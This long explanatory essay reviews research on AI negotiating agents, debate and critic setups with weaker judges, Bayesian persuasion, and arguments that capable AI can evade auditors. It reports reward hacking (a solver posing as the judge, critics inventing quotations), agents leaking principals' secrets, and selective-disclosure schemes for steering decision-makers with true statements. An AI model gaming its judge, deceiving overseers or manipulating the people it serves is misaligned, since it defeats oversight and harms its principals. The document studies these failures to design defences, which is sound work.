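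Current models are not dependable enough for this risk to be ignored. Liu's benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, tests agents that negotiate, which is harder than advising but requires the same discretion. It has 252 situations, such as refund disputes and rental deposits, each played against seven tactics by the other side. An agent succeeds only if it reaches the right outcome without accepting terms worse than its principal's limit, exceeding its authority or revealing a confidence. The 17 models succeeded in 6% to 75% of episodes, while a careful rule-based agent succeeded in 92%. All but one of the models disclosed their principal's limit more often than they accepted terms worse than it.

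Some of the tactics resemble what a negotiator might do under questioning. When the other side gave a pretext for asking about a secret or probed directly for the limit, the models revealed the information in 2% to 56% of episodes. In one exchange, a model recited the last digits of its principal's Social Security number because the other side had asked for them "for security". When an institution claimed that its offer was final and that there was nobody to appeal to, the models appealed in only 56% of episodes, although an appeal was always possible. An adviser that gives up so easily would stop asking once told that "B's position is confidential".

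Adding a sentence that stated the principal's limit reduced the rule-based agent's score from 0.70 to zero. Liu also tried this on two language models, and the principal's score fell by about 0.3 in cases where both versions reached a deal and the original had kept the limit secret. On the one model Liu tested, a set of instructions from an earlier benchmark reduced breaches, but the share of episodes that ended in a deal dropped from 59% to 26%.

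Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Loyal Agents*, tested both of the abilities that an adviser needs: keeping secrets and resisting manipulation. In the tests of secrecy, another model reads the agent's reply and tries to reconstruct the principal's private facts. If *w* is the importance of a fact, from 1 to 3, and *s* is how fully the other model could recover it, from 0 to 1, the leakage score is

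*L* = (sum of *w* × *s*) / (sum of *w*).

Suppose A's limit has an importance of 3, its deadline 2 and its preferred builder 1. If a reply fully reveals the limit and two thirds of the information about the deadline, the leakage is about 72%. In the manipulation tests, the agent must choose an option for its principal using evidence that includes misleading material, such as fabricated endorsements. The correct choice is the one the genuine evidence supports.

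Huang and colleagues also trained three small models on similar cases, with rewards for completing the task, keeping secrets and choosing correctly.

| Model | Leakage | Correct choices despite manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11.3% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 19.3% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 37.0% | 58.6% |
| The same model after training | 5.6% | 71.3% |
| Marin, 8 billion parameters | 56.6% | 51.6% |
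| The same model after training | 13.0% | 80.5% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 57.7% | 53.7% |
| The same model after training | 19.0% | 65.7% |

After training, the small Llama model leaked less than Claude Opus 4.8 but still chose wrongly more than twice as often. The comparison favors the trained models, because their training and test cases came from the same benchmark. Against an unfamiliar opponent, however, the Llama model kept 82.5% of its reduction in leakage and the Qwen model kept 86.5%. The trained models didn't seem to keep secrets by lying. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1% of replies, at similar rates before and after training.

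For Firm A, this suggests that a weak adviser can learn to keep secrets more easily than it can learn to judge what it is told. It may keep A's limit secret and still believe the negotiator's story about B. Training in other skills is no substitute, since teaching the Qwen model mathematics made it much better at the subject but worse at resisting manipulation.

The leaks that remained after training often occurred when the agent made a legitimate request and added a supporting fact that nobody had asked for. For example, A's adviser might rightly demand written proof of B's refusal, then explain that A's board won't approve $6 million without it. A could prevent this particular leak by having one system that hasn't been given A's limit ask the questions, and another that never talks to the negotiator compare the answers with what A can afford. But the questioner would then have less information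 about which claims matter most to A, and would probably waste some questions.

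## Experiments with critics before a weaker judge

An adviser that keeps every secret is still of little use if its objections don't help the listener reach the right conclusion. Researchers study whether objections help by using a critic, a model that examines another model's claim and tells a judge whether it holds. The judge is either a person or a weaker model. Researchers usually compare this setup with consultancy, in which the judge hears one model argue without an opponent.

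*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan and others, 2024) found that debate helped judges who could not see the text under discussion. *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (Kenton and others, 2024) found weak gains or none when the judges could see everything the debaters saw. Firm A would often be like the judges in the second paper, because it can read the same cost estimate as its adviser.

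### When a critic helps

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges weaker than the models they assess, using programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model answers the problem and argues for its answer. The same model, in a separate role as critic, says whether it agrees. A weaker model then sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and judges whether the answer is right.

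The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers. For each of the two verdicts, let *P* be its precision and *H* its hit rate, here the share of the answers deserving that verdict that receive it. The F1 score for the verdict is

F1 = 2*PH* / (*P* + *H*),

and the judge's overall score is the average of its two F1 scores. If 70% of the answers were right, a judge that approved everything would be correct 70% of the time but would score only 41 out of 100, because its F1 score for wrong answers would be zero.

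The table shows how much the critic raised the judge's score compared with consultancy. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

| Strong model | Judge | Task | Gain from the critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion | Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Programming | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
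| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss, 120 billion | gpt-oss, 20 billion | Programming | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5, 35 billion | Qwen3, 4 billion | Programming | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions, so the critic's benefit in the three successful pairings ranged from about 7 to 16 points. The other two results are too close to zero to count as effects.

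Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps only under two conditions. First, the critic must be better at telling right answers from wrong ones than a judge who sees only the answer. The critic had no such advantage in the two pairings without a gain. Second, the judge must verify the critic's claim, not merely summarise it as testimony. The gpt-oss judge often stopped checking after it received a critique.

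The gap in general capability between a model and its judge poorly predicted whether the judge would benefit from a critic. On the programming problems, the largest Qwen model solved 8.5 percentage points more than its judge and the larger gpt-oss model solved 8.7 points more than its judge, but only the Qwen judge gained from a critic.

The evidence for the second condition is weaker than for the first. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, and a critic that is no better than the judge can add little even if the judge checks everything. Elasky and colleagues had only five pairings, so they present their explanation as a hypothesis.

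Where the critic helped, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers that the judge rejected stayed about the same. This is a better result than that of the warden Wachowiak and colleagues tested, whose warnings also made honest agents less successful. When the critics were wrong, they had usually approved a bad answer. They seldom invented faults, but they were free to agree with an answer and were not rewarded for objecting.

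Argument after the critic's opening response had no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only that response reached the same verdict as judges who saw the whole exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. Adding a second advocate did not help as adding a critic did. When Elasky and colleagues added another copy of the strong model to defend an answer of its own, the larger Qwen judge did not improve significantly, and the smallest judge's score fell by 5.6 points. If these results carry over to negotiation, Firm A would learn more from one independent objection than from another explanation by the negotiator.

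A critic also made up for much of the judge's weakness. Under consultancy, the 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge scored 69.2 and the 122-billion-parameter model scored 80.5. With a critic, the two judges scored almost the same, 83.3 and 83.7. The three firms might therefore gain as much from a good critic as from a larger auditor.

The smaller judge scored low under consultancy partly because its instructions told it to distrust the answer's defender and construct its own check. Simpler instructions raised the score to 77.4. The sceptical instructions seem to have led the judge to reject correct answers, sometimes using counterexamples that contained arithmetic errors. But the gpt-oss judge did worse with the simpler instructions, so the firms would have to test an auditor's instructions on the model they use.

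### People and models as judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) examined whether debate can correct a judge who starts with a mistaken belief. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments, one defending a true statement and the other a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose between the statements before and after reading the debate. In all, 507 people took part in five versions of the experiment.

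Among people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among those who questioned a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

People's accuracy improved by a statistically significant amount after debate, but they were still far from reliable. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, who initially did worse than guessing. By a rough calculation, their final accuracy is not clearly above 50%, and the nine-point difference from the consultancy group could also be due to chance.

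The results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this drop was not statistically significant, and it also did worse after consultancy. Three other models from Google and OpenAI showed no significant change. All three small open models got worse, and the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. A weak auditor that would have been right on its own can evidently reach the wrong answer after seeing capable arguments on both sides.

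Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The stronger models had probably retained many of the facts from their training, so debate gave them less new information than it gave the human participants. This does not explain why Gemma got so much worse. Gemma may have been unable to assess the arguments.

### Panels of judges

The firms could appoint several auditors in the hope that their errors would cancel out. To test this with people, Carro and colleagues combined individual answers into group votes. Majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Votes weighted by each person's stated confidence went from 45.8% to 65.3%, the best result of any method. In groups that talked after reading the debate, discussion did not improve individual accuracy, which was 63.0% before it and 62.2% after.

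In panels of models, the researchers instructed some judges to start with a correct belief about the topic and others with a false one. Half of the panels had a majority with the false belief, so accuracy started at around 50% in panels of identical models. Voting after the debate did not significantly improve accuracy. Requiring three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to reach a consensus lowered it from 49.0% to 44.0%, and panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three.

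The judges tended to switch to the majority's answer, even when it was wrong. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges that discussed the question but didn't have to agree, a judge that alone had the right answer abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while one that alone had the wrong answer corrected it only 17.7% of the time.

Panels drawn from different models showed the reverse pattern, most clearly with seven judges. Minority judges gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and corrected a wrong one 27.8% of the time. Discussion raised the panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. These panels also used different personas, so it's unclear whether the improvement came from the models or the personas.

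If the three firms use a panel, each auditor should record its verdict before seeing the others'. A panel of different models also looks safer than several copies of one model, because copies can share a mistake and persuade a dissenter to adopt it.

### What critics learn when they are rewarded for winning

None of the critics or debaters described so far were trained to win over the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) gave models this training. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model practises tasks and receives rewards based on another model's judgement. Reward hacking means earning those rewards by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

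The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise solutions. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they did not train. It voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share *r* of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was 1 − *r*. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it did this in about 90% of its solutions. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

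With a critic, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and stayed near its peak as training continued. A solver trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two-point improvement, because a developer with no answer key can't tell when accuracy has begun to fall. A developer that trained a negotiator on a judge's impression of how well the negotiator had treated its principals would have the same problem.

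The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. The solver exploited this judge faster, and a single critique gave it less protection than it gave the standard judge. An extra round, in which the solver answered the critique, raised accuracy almost to the level of the standard judge with one critique. The extra round did not help the standard judge.

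The critics also learned to exploit the judge. Early in training they often conceded that a solution was correct, but later they rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. Against the standard judge, they pointed out steps the solver had skipped and quibbled over the wording of problems. Against the weakened judge, they mostly bluffed. They invented quotations from the solution, falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and used bold type and capitals for emphasis.

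In preliminary tests without a word limit, critics won almost every time by writing at great length. Limits of 50 to 150 words kept the contest balanced but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think critics will exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Even a critic that can tell whether a solution is correct may have trouble convincing the judge. When Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers to train a critic to classify solutions, it learned to classify them accurately. When they rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were hard to change or too noisy to learn from.

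In other preliminary tests, using a critic that did not train alongside the solver worked no better than using no critic. An adviser that Firm A buys once and never updates could similarly fall behind a negotiator whose developer keeps training it.

### Judges swayed by presentation

A debater can also influence a judge without inventing facts. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used language models to write debates about four detective stories. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Both were told to use only facts from the story.

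The researchers made 64 altered versions in which one side argued manipulatively, by making its arguments longer than necessary, using professional-sounding jargon, relying on a logical fallacy, or repeatedly returning to facts from the opening to anchor the reader's judgement. The manipulative side accused the culprit in half of the versions and the innocent suspect in the other half. The researchers kept only versions that moved at least one of six language models towards the manipulative side and none away from it, so an unselected set might have had less effect.

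Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a suspect. They chose the first speaker's suspect 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a manipulative style and 49.7% when the second speaker did. Half of this difference, 8.6 percentage points, is the average shift towards the manipulative speaker's suspect, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 14.2 points. The estimates for the four styles ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, but the study was too small to confirm any of them separately.

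Even when the debates had not been manipulated, people who read them identified the culprit about as often as if they had guessed. The published percentages imply that those who read one of the four unaltered debates were right 37 times out of 72.

Liu and colleagues also report that people were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They interpret this as an advantage of speaking first, but the truthful side always spoke first in the same two stories and second in the other two, so the difference could be due to the stories rather than the speaking order.

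People's impressions were almost useless for detecting the manipulation. When asked afterwards, 55% of those who had read a manipulated debate said they had noticed biased arguing, but so did 49% of those who had read an unaltered one.

Confidence was no guide to accuracy either, since people who gave the two highest confidence ratings were right less than half the time. But in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, people who were at least 85% confident after a debate were right 75% of the time. Firm A therefore can't assume that it is right just because it feels sure after hearing both sides.

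Nine of the 242 people whose written explanations the researchers analysed based their choice on a contradiction or inconsistency, and all nine identified the culprit. Eight of them had read a manipulated debate, and only two of those eight sided with the manipulated speaker, compared with 63% of everyone else. But all nine were given the easiest story, in which 72% of the people who gave explanations were right. At that rate, nine people chosen at random would all be right about one time in twenty.

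The result is still worth testing with more people, because auditors could easily be told to look for contradictions. Relying on physical evidence seemed less protective. People who did so were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, but they sided with the manipulated speaker about as often as the others did.

### Why the studies disagree

The four studies make different comparisons. Elasky and colleagues compare a critic with a lone advocate, while Carro and colleagues mainly compare judges before and after a debate. Kenton and colleagues measure what happens over the course of training. Liu and colleagues compare debates with different manipulations. Their results show that debate can be a weak safeguard, but not that people would do better without it, because the study has no condition in which a manipulative advocate speaks unopposed.

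The judges also differed in how much they could check. A judge can work through a program by hand or test a proposed rule against the examples in a logic puzzle. Judges of the detective debates saw only what the two speakers selected from the original story, so they could notice a contradiction but not discover a relevant fact that both speakers had left out.

The experiments also differed in how much the judge could learn from a critic's disagreement. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with a correct answer, so its disagreement was evidence that something was wrong. Carro and Liu and their colleagues always assigned one debater to the false side, so the judge heard a capable argument for a falsehood every time. In the training experiment, the critics eventually objected to almost everything, so the judge could learn very little from an objection alone.

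This may also explain why rebuttals helped only the weakened judge in the training experiment. A reply can expose an invented quotation, which helps a judge that doesn't check quotations. A reply has less to correct when the critic is honest or the judge checks the critic's claims. None of the studies tested this explanation directly.

### When an adviser contradicts the negotiator

Suppose the negotiator tells Firm A that its share must rise because the plant's pumps need replacing every five years. Firm A's adviser objects that the manufacturer's manual lists their life as ten years. The adviser probably knows more about pumps than Firm A's finance director, and the director can check the manual. Both of Elasky and colleagues' conditions can therefore be met, and the objection is likely to be useful.

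An objection to the negotiator's account of B's offer meets neither condition, because only the common auditor can see B's conversation. A should not lower its trust in the negotiator much until the auditor has checked.

In either case, A should pay more attention to the adviser's reason for disagreeing than to the disagreement itself. If A rewarded its adviser for every objection, the adviser could learn to object to everything, as the trained critics nearly did. A could guard against this by also asking the adviser which claims it accepts, and by recording how often its objections turn out to be right.

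A should also look up any words the adviser attributes to the negotiator. A simple text search would have exposed the quotations the trained critics invented. A length limit on objections would make this easier, as long as the adviser can attach documents when a point needs more explanation.

How many rounds the finance director needs to hear probably depends on what the director can check. If the director can verify the objection, one short statement may be enough. If the director can't follow the engineering, the results with the weakened judge suggest letting the negotiator reply once. A longer exchange might favour the better persuader.

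Elasky and colleagues recommend testing in advance whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge will verify what the critic says. The firms could do this with statements from a completed negotiation whose truth they have since established. A's staff and the adviser would separately classify the same statements, and the staff would then classify new ones with the adviser's comments. If the comments made no difference, comparing the adviser's classifications with those the staff made alone would show whether the adviser lacked skill or the staff had failed to use its advice.

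### Disputes without a correct answer

Such a test needs statements known to be true or false. All four studies had an answer key: a set of software tests, a completed puzzle, a number, a factual statement or the name of a culprit. The question of whether someone was treated fairly often has no such key.

A's adviser could reasonably call it fair to divide the gains equally, with A paying $5 million, B $4 million and C $3 million. But if the firms shared the cost in proportion to their limits, A would pay $4.8 million, B $4 million and C $3.2 million. A's adviser could reasonably use that standard to object that equal gains make A pay $200,000 too much, while C's adviser would defend equal gains. Neither adviser would have said anything false, and the auditor could not establish which was the better critic.

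Elasky and colleagues found a milder form of this problem in a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, 552 of which had instructions that allowed more than one reasonable reading. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the official test required nine. If a critic warned that a program producing ten would fail the test, and the program's author replied that it followed the instructions, both would be telling the truth.

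In their earlier debates on the uncorrected tasks, judges approved 90% of the answers that the tests counted as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the answer. The researchers traced the higher approval rate to faults in the tasks and tests. They then revised 768 tasks and excluded four that they could not make unambiguous without changing the problem.

The firms could do something similar by agreeing on a standard of fairness before they negotiate. If they chose equal gains and the auditor knew their true limits, A's adviser could object to a specific figure and the auditor could check it. Without an agreed standard, a critic can still expose false statements and arithmetic errors. But Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble distinguishing persuasive arguments from sound ones in subjective matters, and none of the four studies tested critics on such matters.

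## Steering the parties with true statements

A negotiator can also steer the firms by choosing which facts they learn, without saying anything a critic could refute. Economists study this as Bayesian persuasion. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, and assumes that recipients know where the information comes from and respond rationally. The theory leaves out lies, flattery and pressure, so it shows how much a negotiator could achieve even if every statement in the auditor's record were true.

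*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) introduced the idea with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. The judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts when guilt seems at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants convictions and decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, but must report the full outcome honestly. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best investigation leads to convictions in 60%, even though the judge knows that the prosecutor designed it to get convictions.

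### One message for all three firms

To apply the same numbers to the three firms, suppose the waste-water plant is running and the negotiator proposes changes to it, such as new pumps or a different operator. Each proposal is either good for all three firms or bad for all three, and 30% are good. A firm votes for a proposal if it thinks the proposal is at least 50% likely to be good, and two votes are enough to pass it. The negotiator wants every proposal to pass.

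The negotiator commits to a reporting policy before it knows whether a proposal is good. The policy is a rule for what the negotiator will tell each firm in either case, and the firms know the rule. Each firm acts only on its own belief and doesn't consider what the others' votes might reveal. Without any information, the firms would reject every proposal, since 30% is below their threshold.

If the negotiator discloses everything, the firms pass the good proposals and reject the rest, so 30% pass.

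The negotiator can do better by commissioning a review that passes every good proposal and some of the bad ones, and announcing the result to all three firms. If the review passes a share *x* of the bad proposals, a firm that hears "passed" believes the proposal is good with probability

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

This is at least 0.5 if *x* is at most 3/7, or about 43%. When *x* is 3/7, out of 1,000 proposals, the review passes all 300 good ones and 300 of the 700 bad ones. The firms vote for all 600, so they approve 60% of the proposals. The negotiator has told them the truth each time, and a firm would not be right more often if it ignored the review.

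No common message can get more than 60% of proposals passed, however capable the negotiator is. A rational firm's beliefs after hearing the messages must average to the 30% it started with. If the firm were at least 50% confident more than 60% of the time, the average would be above 30%. In general, if a share *p* of proposals are good and the firms require a confidence *t* higher than *p*, at most *p*/*t* of the proposals can pass.

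### Different messages in private

*Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies a sender who commits to a policy for sending a private message to each of several people, who then decide whether to adopt a product. The same method works in a vote. When a proposal is bad, the negotiator needs only two of the three firms' votes, so it gains nothing by persuading the third.

Suppose the negotiator arranges a separate review for each firm, and a pass means "accept". A firm will follow this advice only if at least half of the proposals it is advised to accept are good. Since 300 proposals are good, each firm can be advised to accept at most 300 bad ones, which allows 900 such messages across the three firms. A bad proposal needs two firms to accept it, so 450 bad proposals can be approved. With the 300 good ones, that makes 750 of the 1,000 proposals, or 75%.

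| Proposals | Firm A hears | Firm B hears | Firm C hears | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 good | accept | accept | accept | passes |
| 150 bad | accept | accept | reject | passes |
| 150 bad | accept | reject | accept | passes |
| 150 bad | reject | accept | accept | passes |
| 250 bad | reject | reject | reject | fails |

Firm A hears "accept" 600 times, and the proposal is good in 300 of those cases, as the policy specified. If A, B and C keep score, each will find that its own votes are right 700 times out of 1,000. But with these private messages, the group makes the right decision only 550 times, compared with 700 if the firms had ignored the negotiator and rejected everything.

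### What comparison achieves

Whenever a bad proposal passes under this policy, two firms have received the message "accept" and one has received "reject". Anyone who sees all three messages can therefore expose the scheme without knowing anything about pumps. If the firms rejected every proposal that drew mixed messages, only the good ones would pass.

A negotiator that expects auditors to compare its messages will send everyone the same one, and 60% of proposals will pass. Comparison therefore cuts the excess over full disclosure by a third, from 45 percentage points to 30. The remaining 300 bad proposals still pass, with no inconsistency for an auditor to find.

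The firms don't all have to share their messages. If A and C show each other theirs, they always have the same information and vote the same way. Their two votes decide the outcome, so the negotiator has to persuade them together and can't exceed 60%. If it didn't expect them to talk, it would do even worse, because the only bad proposals to pass would be the 150 on which both had heard "accept". *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (2024) studies cases like this, between fully public and fully private messages, and how much a sender gives up to remain persuasive when some messages leak.

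If the firms can reconsider after a split vote, they can also vote openly instead of comparing messages. Good proposals pass unanimously in this example, so a two-to-one vote means the proposal is bad.

However, the value of comparison depends on the voting rule. Kerman and Tenev (2024) show in *Information design for weighted voting* that when voters act only on their own beliefs, a common message is the sender's best choice if and only if someone has a veto. In one example, a chief executive wants shareholders to approve a takeover that has a one in three chance of being profitable. Five shareholders hold 3, 1, 1, 1 and 1 votes, and approval takes four votes. Private messages can win approval 11 times in 12. If a small shareholder sells to the largest one, the largest then has four votes and can block any proposal. The chance of approval falls to two in three, the same as with a common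 message.

The original contract to build the plant needed all three signatures, so every firm had a veto. If the firms had faced a single shared question about that contract, private messages would not have raised the negotiator's success above 60%, and comparison would not have reduced it. The firms also had different interests. A had to judge whether $6 million was a good price for it, and C had to judge the same about $2.5 million, so the negotiator could mislead each firm about its own price without contradicting itself.

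The firms in the example are also rather naive voters. When Firm A hears "accept" about a good proposal, the other two firms vote for it anyway. A's vote decides the result only when the proposal is bad, so A should vote no. Kerman and Tenev call voters who reason this way sophisticated. With sophisticated voters, the sender does best to persuade slightly more of them than it needs, so that no single vote is decisive. It can often still do better this way than with a common message. Kerman and Tenev also cite many experiments in which people voted according to their own beliefs.

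### Choosing what to show afterwards

The model's least realistic assumption is that the negotiator commits to a policy. A real negotiator could promise one policy and follow another. If it could say "passed" without proof, it would say so about every proposal, and rational firms would ignore the claim.

But a sender can make up for a lack of commitment by choosing which genuine results to show. In Arieli and Stewart (2025), *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, a sender privately runs a number of experiments and shows the receiver whichever outcomes it likes. It can hide outcomes but not alter them, and the receiver doesn't know how many experiments it was able to run. One of the paper's examples is a drug company that runs several clinical trials and submits only some of them. Under fairly general conditions, the sender does as well as it would with full commitment.

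To see how this works, suppose that the negotiator always commissions two independent reviews of each proposal and shows the firms only the better result. The firms know that it does this. It chooses a strict type of review, which passes every good proposal and only 24.4% of bad ones. The chance that a bad proposal passes at least one of the two is

1 − (1 − 0.244)² ≈ 0.43,

the same 3/7 as before. Firms that allow for the hidden review are again 50% confident when they see a pass, and 60% of proposals go through. A firm that overlooked the hidden review would be about 64% confident.

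Arieli and Stewart's result requires that the sender can always run at least one experiment. The receiver must also have some response, here rejecting the proposal, that the sender never prefers to the responses it is trying to get. Arieli and Stewart note that Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, using a stricter definition of equilibrium in a related model, found conditions under which the sender falls short.

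An auditor who certifies only that statements are true therefore gives the negotiator the credibility it needs, because the firms would ignore an unproven "passed" but act on a certified one. Requiring the negotiator to show both reviews would not be enough to protect the firms. It could switch to laxer reviews that each pass about 65% of bad proposals, so that 3/7 of bad proposals pass both. The firms would be better protected if somebody else chose the reviews.

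The firms could also raise their threshold. If they refused any proposal less than 75% likely to be good, and the negotiator believed they would, at most 0.3/0.75 = 40% of proposals would pass with a common message. That is 400 out of 1,000, of which only 100 would be bad. This works only if the firms stick to the threshold, which means turning down a proposal that is 60% likely to be good even though accepting it would be the better bet.

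### Strategies that nobody has thought of

All these calculations assume that the auditor knows what the negotiator can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic, doubts that people could know this about a system much more capable than themselves.

*Vinge's Principle*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, argues that in any domain too complicated for perfect play, a less intelligent agent can't predict the exact moves of a more intelligent one. For example, anyone who could predict exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making the predicted moves.

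Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, extends this from single moves to whole strategies. An agent is uncontainable in some domain if people can't hold all its possible strategies in mind or say precisely what it can and can't do. In the strong form, the agent relies on facts that people don't know, and they wouldn't recognise its strategy as good even if they saw it in advance. His example is an eleventh-century reader who may want a cool house and have sensible ideas about using river water, but can't tell from a sketch of an air conditioner that the machine would work.

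In *AGI Ruin*, an essay on the website of the research institute MIRI, he applies the argument to checking an AI system's output. Such a system searches options that people don't consider, and its outputs affect a world that people only partly understand. He argues that if people can work out everything a plan will do before the system carries it out, the system must be much weaker than humans in that domain. He regards the human mind as a particularly dangerous domain because people understand it so poorly. His examples of its odd behaviour include optical illusions and hypnosis. A system could defeat a person there with a strategy that looked like magic, because the person could see the strategy and still not understand why it worked.

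Yudkowsky's argument is about AI systems powerful enough to kill everyone, and it doesn't establish how large a capability gap has to be before an auditor fails. But it applies to some degree to an auditor who works from a list of known tricks, such as false deadlines, contradictory statements and leaked limits. The list can include only tricks its writers had thought of. A more capable negotiator may find others, and it has a reason to look for them if it knows the list.

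The auditor in the earlier example catches 80% of manipulative negotiations, wrongly flags 10% of honest ones, and reads 1,000 negotiations, of which 50 are manipulative. Suppose 40 of the 50 now use tricks that aren't on the list, and the auditor flags these no more often than honest negotiations. It catches 8 of the 10 familiar cases and, by luck, 4 of the 40 unfamiliar ones. The 38 it misses are among the 893 negotiations it passes, so 4.3% of the passed negotiations are manipulative, compared with 5% of all negotiations. The firms learn almost nothing from a finding of no misconduct, and testing the auditor on familiar tricks would not reveal this.

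### Judging results instead of methods

The chess example also suggests a reply. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* points out that as a chess program gets stronger, people become less sure of its next move but more sure that it will win. The entry rejects the idea that people can know nothing about agents smarter than themselves. Similarly, the auditor may not be able to guess how a negotiator rewarded for closing deals will influence Firm A, but it can guess that the firm that is easiest to push will pay too much, and then check the price.

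This method works best when there are many similar decisions and someone eventually learns how each one turned out. If the firms in the voting example kept their messages and votes secret, they could still notice that only 300 of the 750 proposals they adopted (40%) were good, whereas a common message would have given them at least 50%. Even when the method works, it is slow. By a standard calculation, the firms would need about 150 adopted proposals for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

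Evidence from the outcome is much weaker for a single contract, because the auditor can't tell from a price of $6 million how the negotiator reached it. The auditor also learns the result too late if A can't get out of the contract. A negotiator might also behave well in small deals so that the firms trust it with a large one. *AGI Ruin* warns against inferring an AI system's intentions from its behaviour, because a system that understands its situation can choose what people see.

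### Recognising a trick without inventing it

An auditor reads messages the negotiator has already written, so it doesn't have to predict them. Similarly, a chess arbiter can enforce the rules against a grandmaster whose moves the arbiter could never have found. Vinge's principle, which is about prediction, is therefore not enough to show that the auditor will fail. For that, a sceptic needs the strong form of uncontainability, in which people can't recognise the strategy even when they see it.

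Recognising good work is often much easier than producing it. A researcher may need months to write a paper that a colleague can judge in an afternoon. But whole fields have relied for years on studies that later turned out to be wrong, so how much easier it is depends on the subject and how much evidence the reader can check.

The voting example contains both kinds of case. Devising the private messages that get 75% of proposals through takes some mathematics, but an auditor who had never heard of Bayesian persuasion could see that B heard "accept" and C heard "reject". The common message is harder to check, because the auditor would see one review, truthfully reported to everyone. Nothing in it would look like a trick unless the auditor also knew that the review passes 43% of bad proposals, which would make the problem obvious. An auditor without that figure is a little like the eleventh-century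 reader, who lacked the facts needed to understand the sketch.

Recognition is thus a good defence when a trick leaves a mismatch between two records or when the auditor can obtain the missing fact, but a poor one against influence that works through the listener's psychology, where the auditor may not know which fact is missing. Some AI persuasion can be understood without new science, such as the advantage that the AI systems in Hackenburg and colleagues' study seem to have gained from making more factual claims.

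### Limiting what the negotiator may say

Yudkowsky accepts that a very narrow domain can contain even a superior intelligence. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. The firms could narrow the negotiation in a similar way. If the negotiator may send each of the three firms only the word "accept" or "reject", there are eight possible combinations of messages about a proposal. The auditor can list all eight and decide in advance how to handle each.

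Such a limit would remove flattery, invented deadlines and any unfamiliar technique that depends on wording, but it would not reduce Bayesian persuasion at all. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that whatever a sender can achieve with any set of messages, it can also achieve with bare recommendations that the receiver follows. A negotiator with a two-word vocabulary could still get 60% of the proposals through, because its influence comes from the rule it uses to choose a word based on the facts.

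The mathematical limit holds for a negotiator of any capability, but only if the firms understand the policy and reason correctly about it. Yudkowsky's worry about human minds is a reason to doubt that they would. Restricting the negotiator to two words leaves it far fewer ways to disturb their reasoning, so the firms are more likely to stay within the 60% limit. To get below 60%, they have to control which facts the negotiator reports or who produces them.

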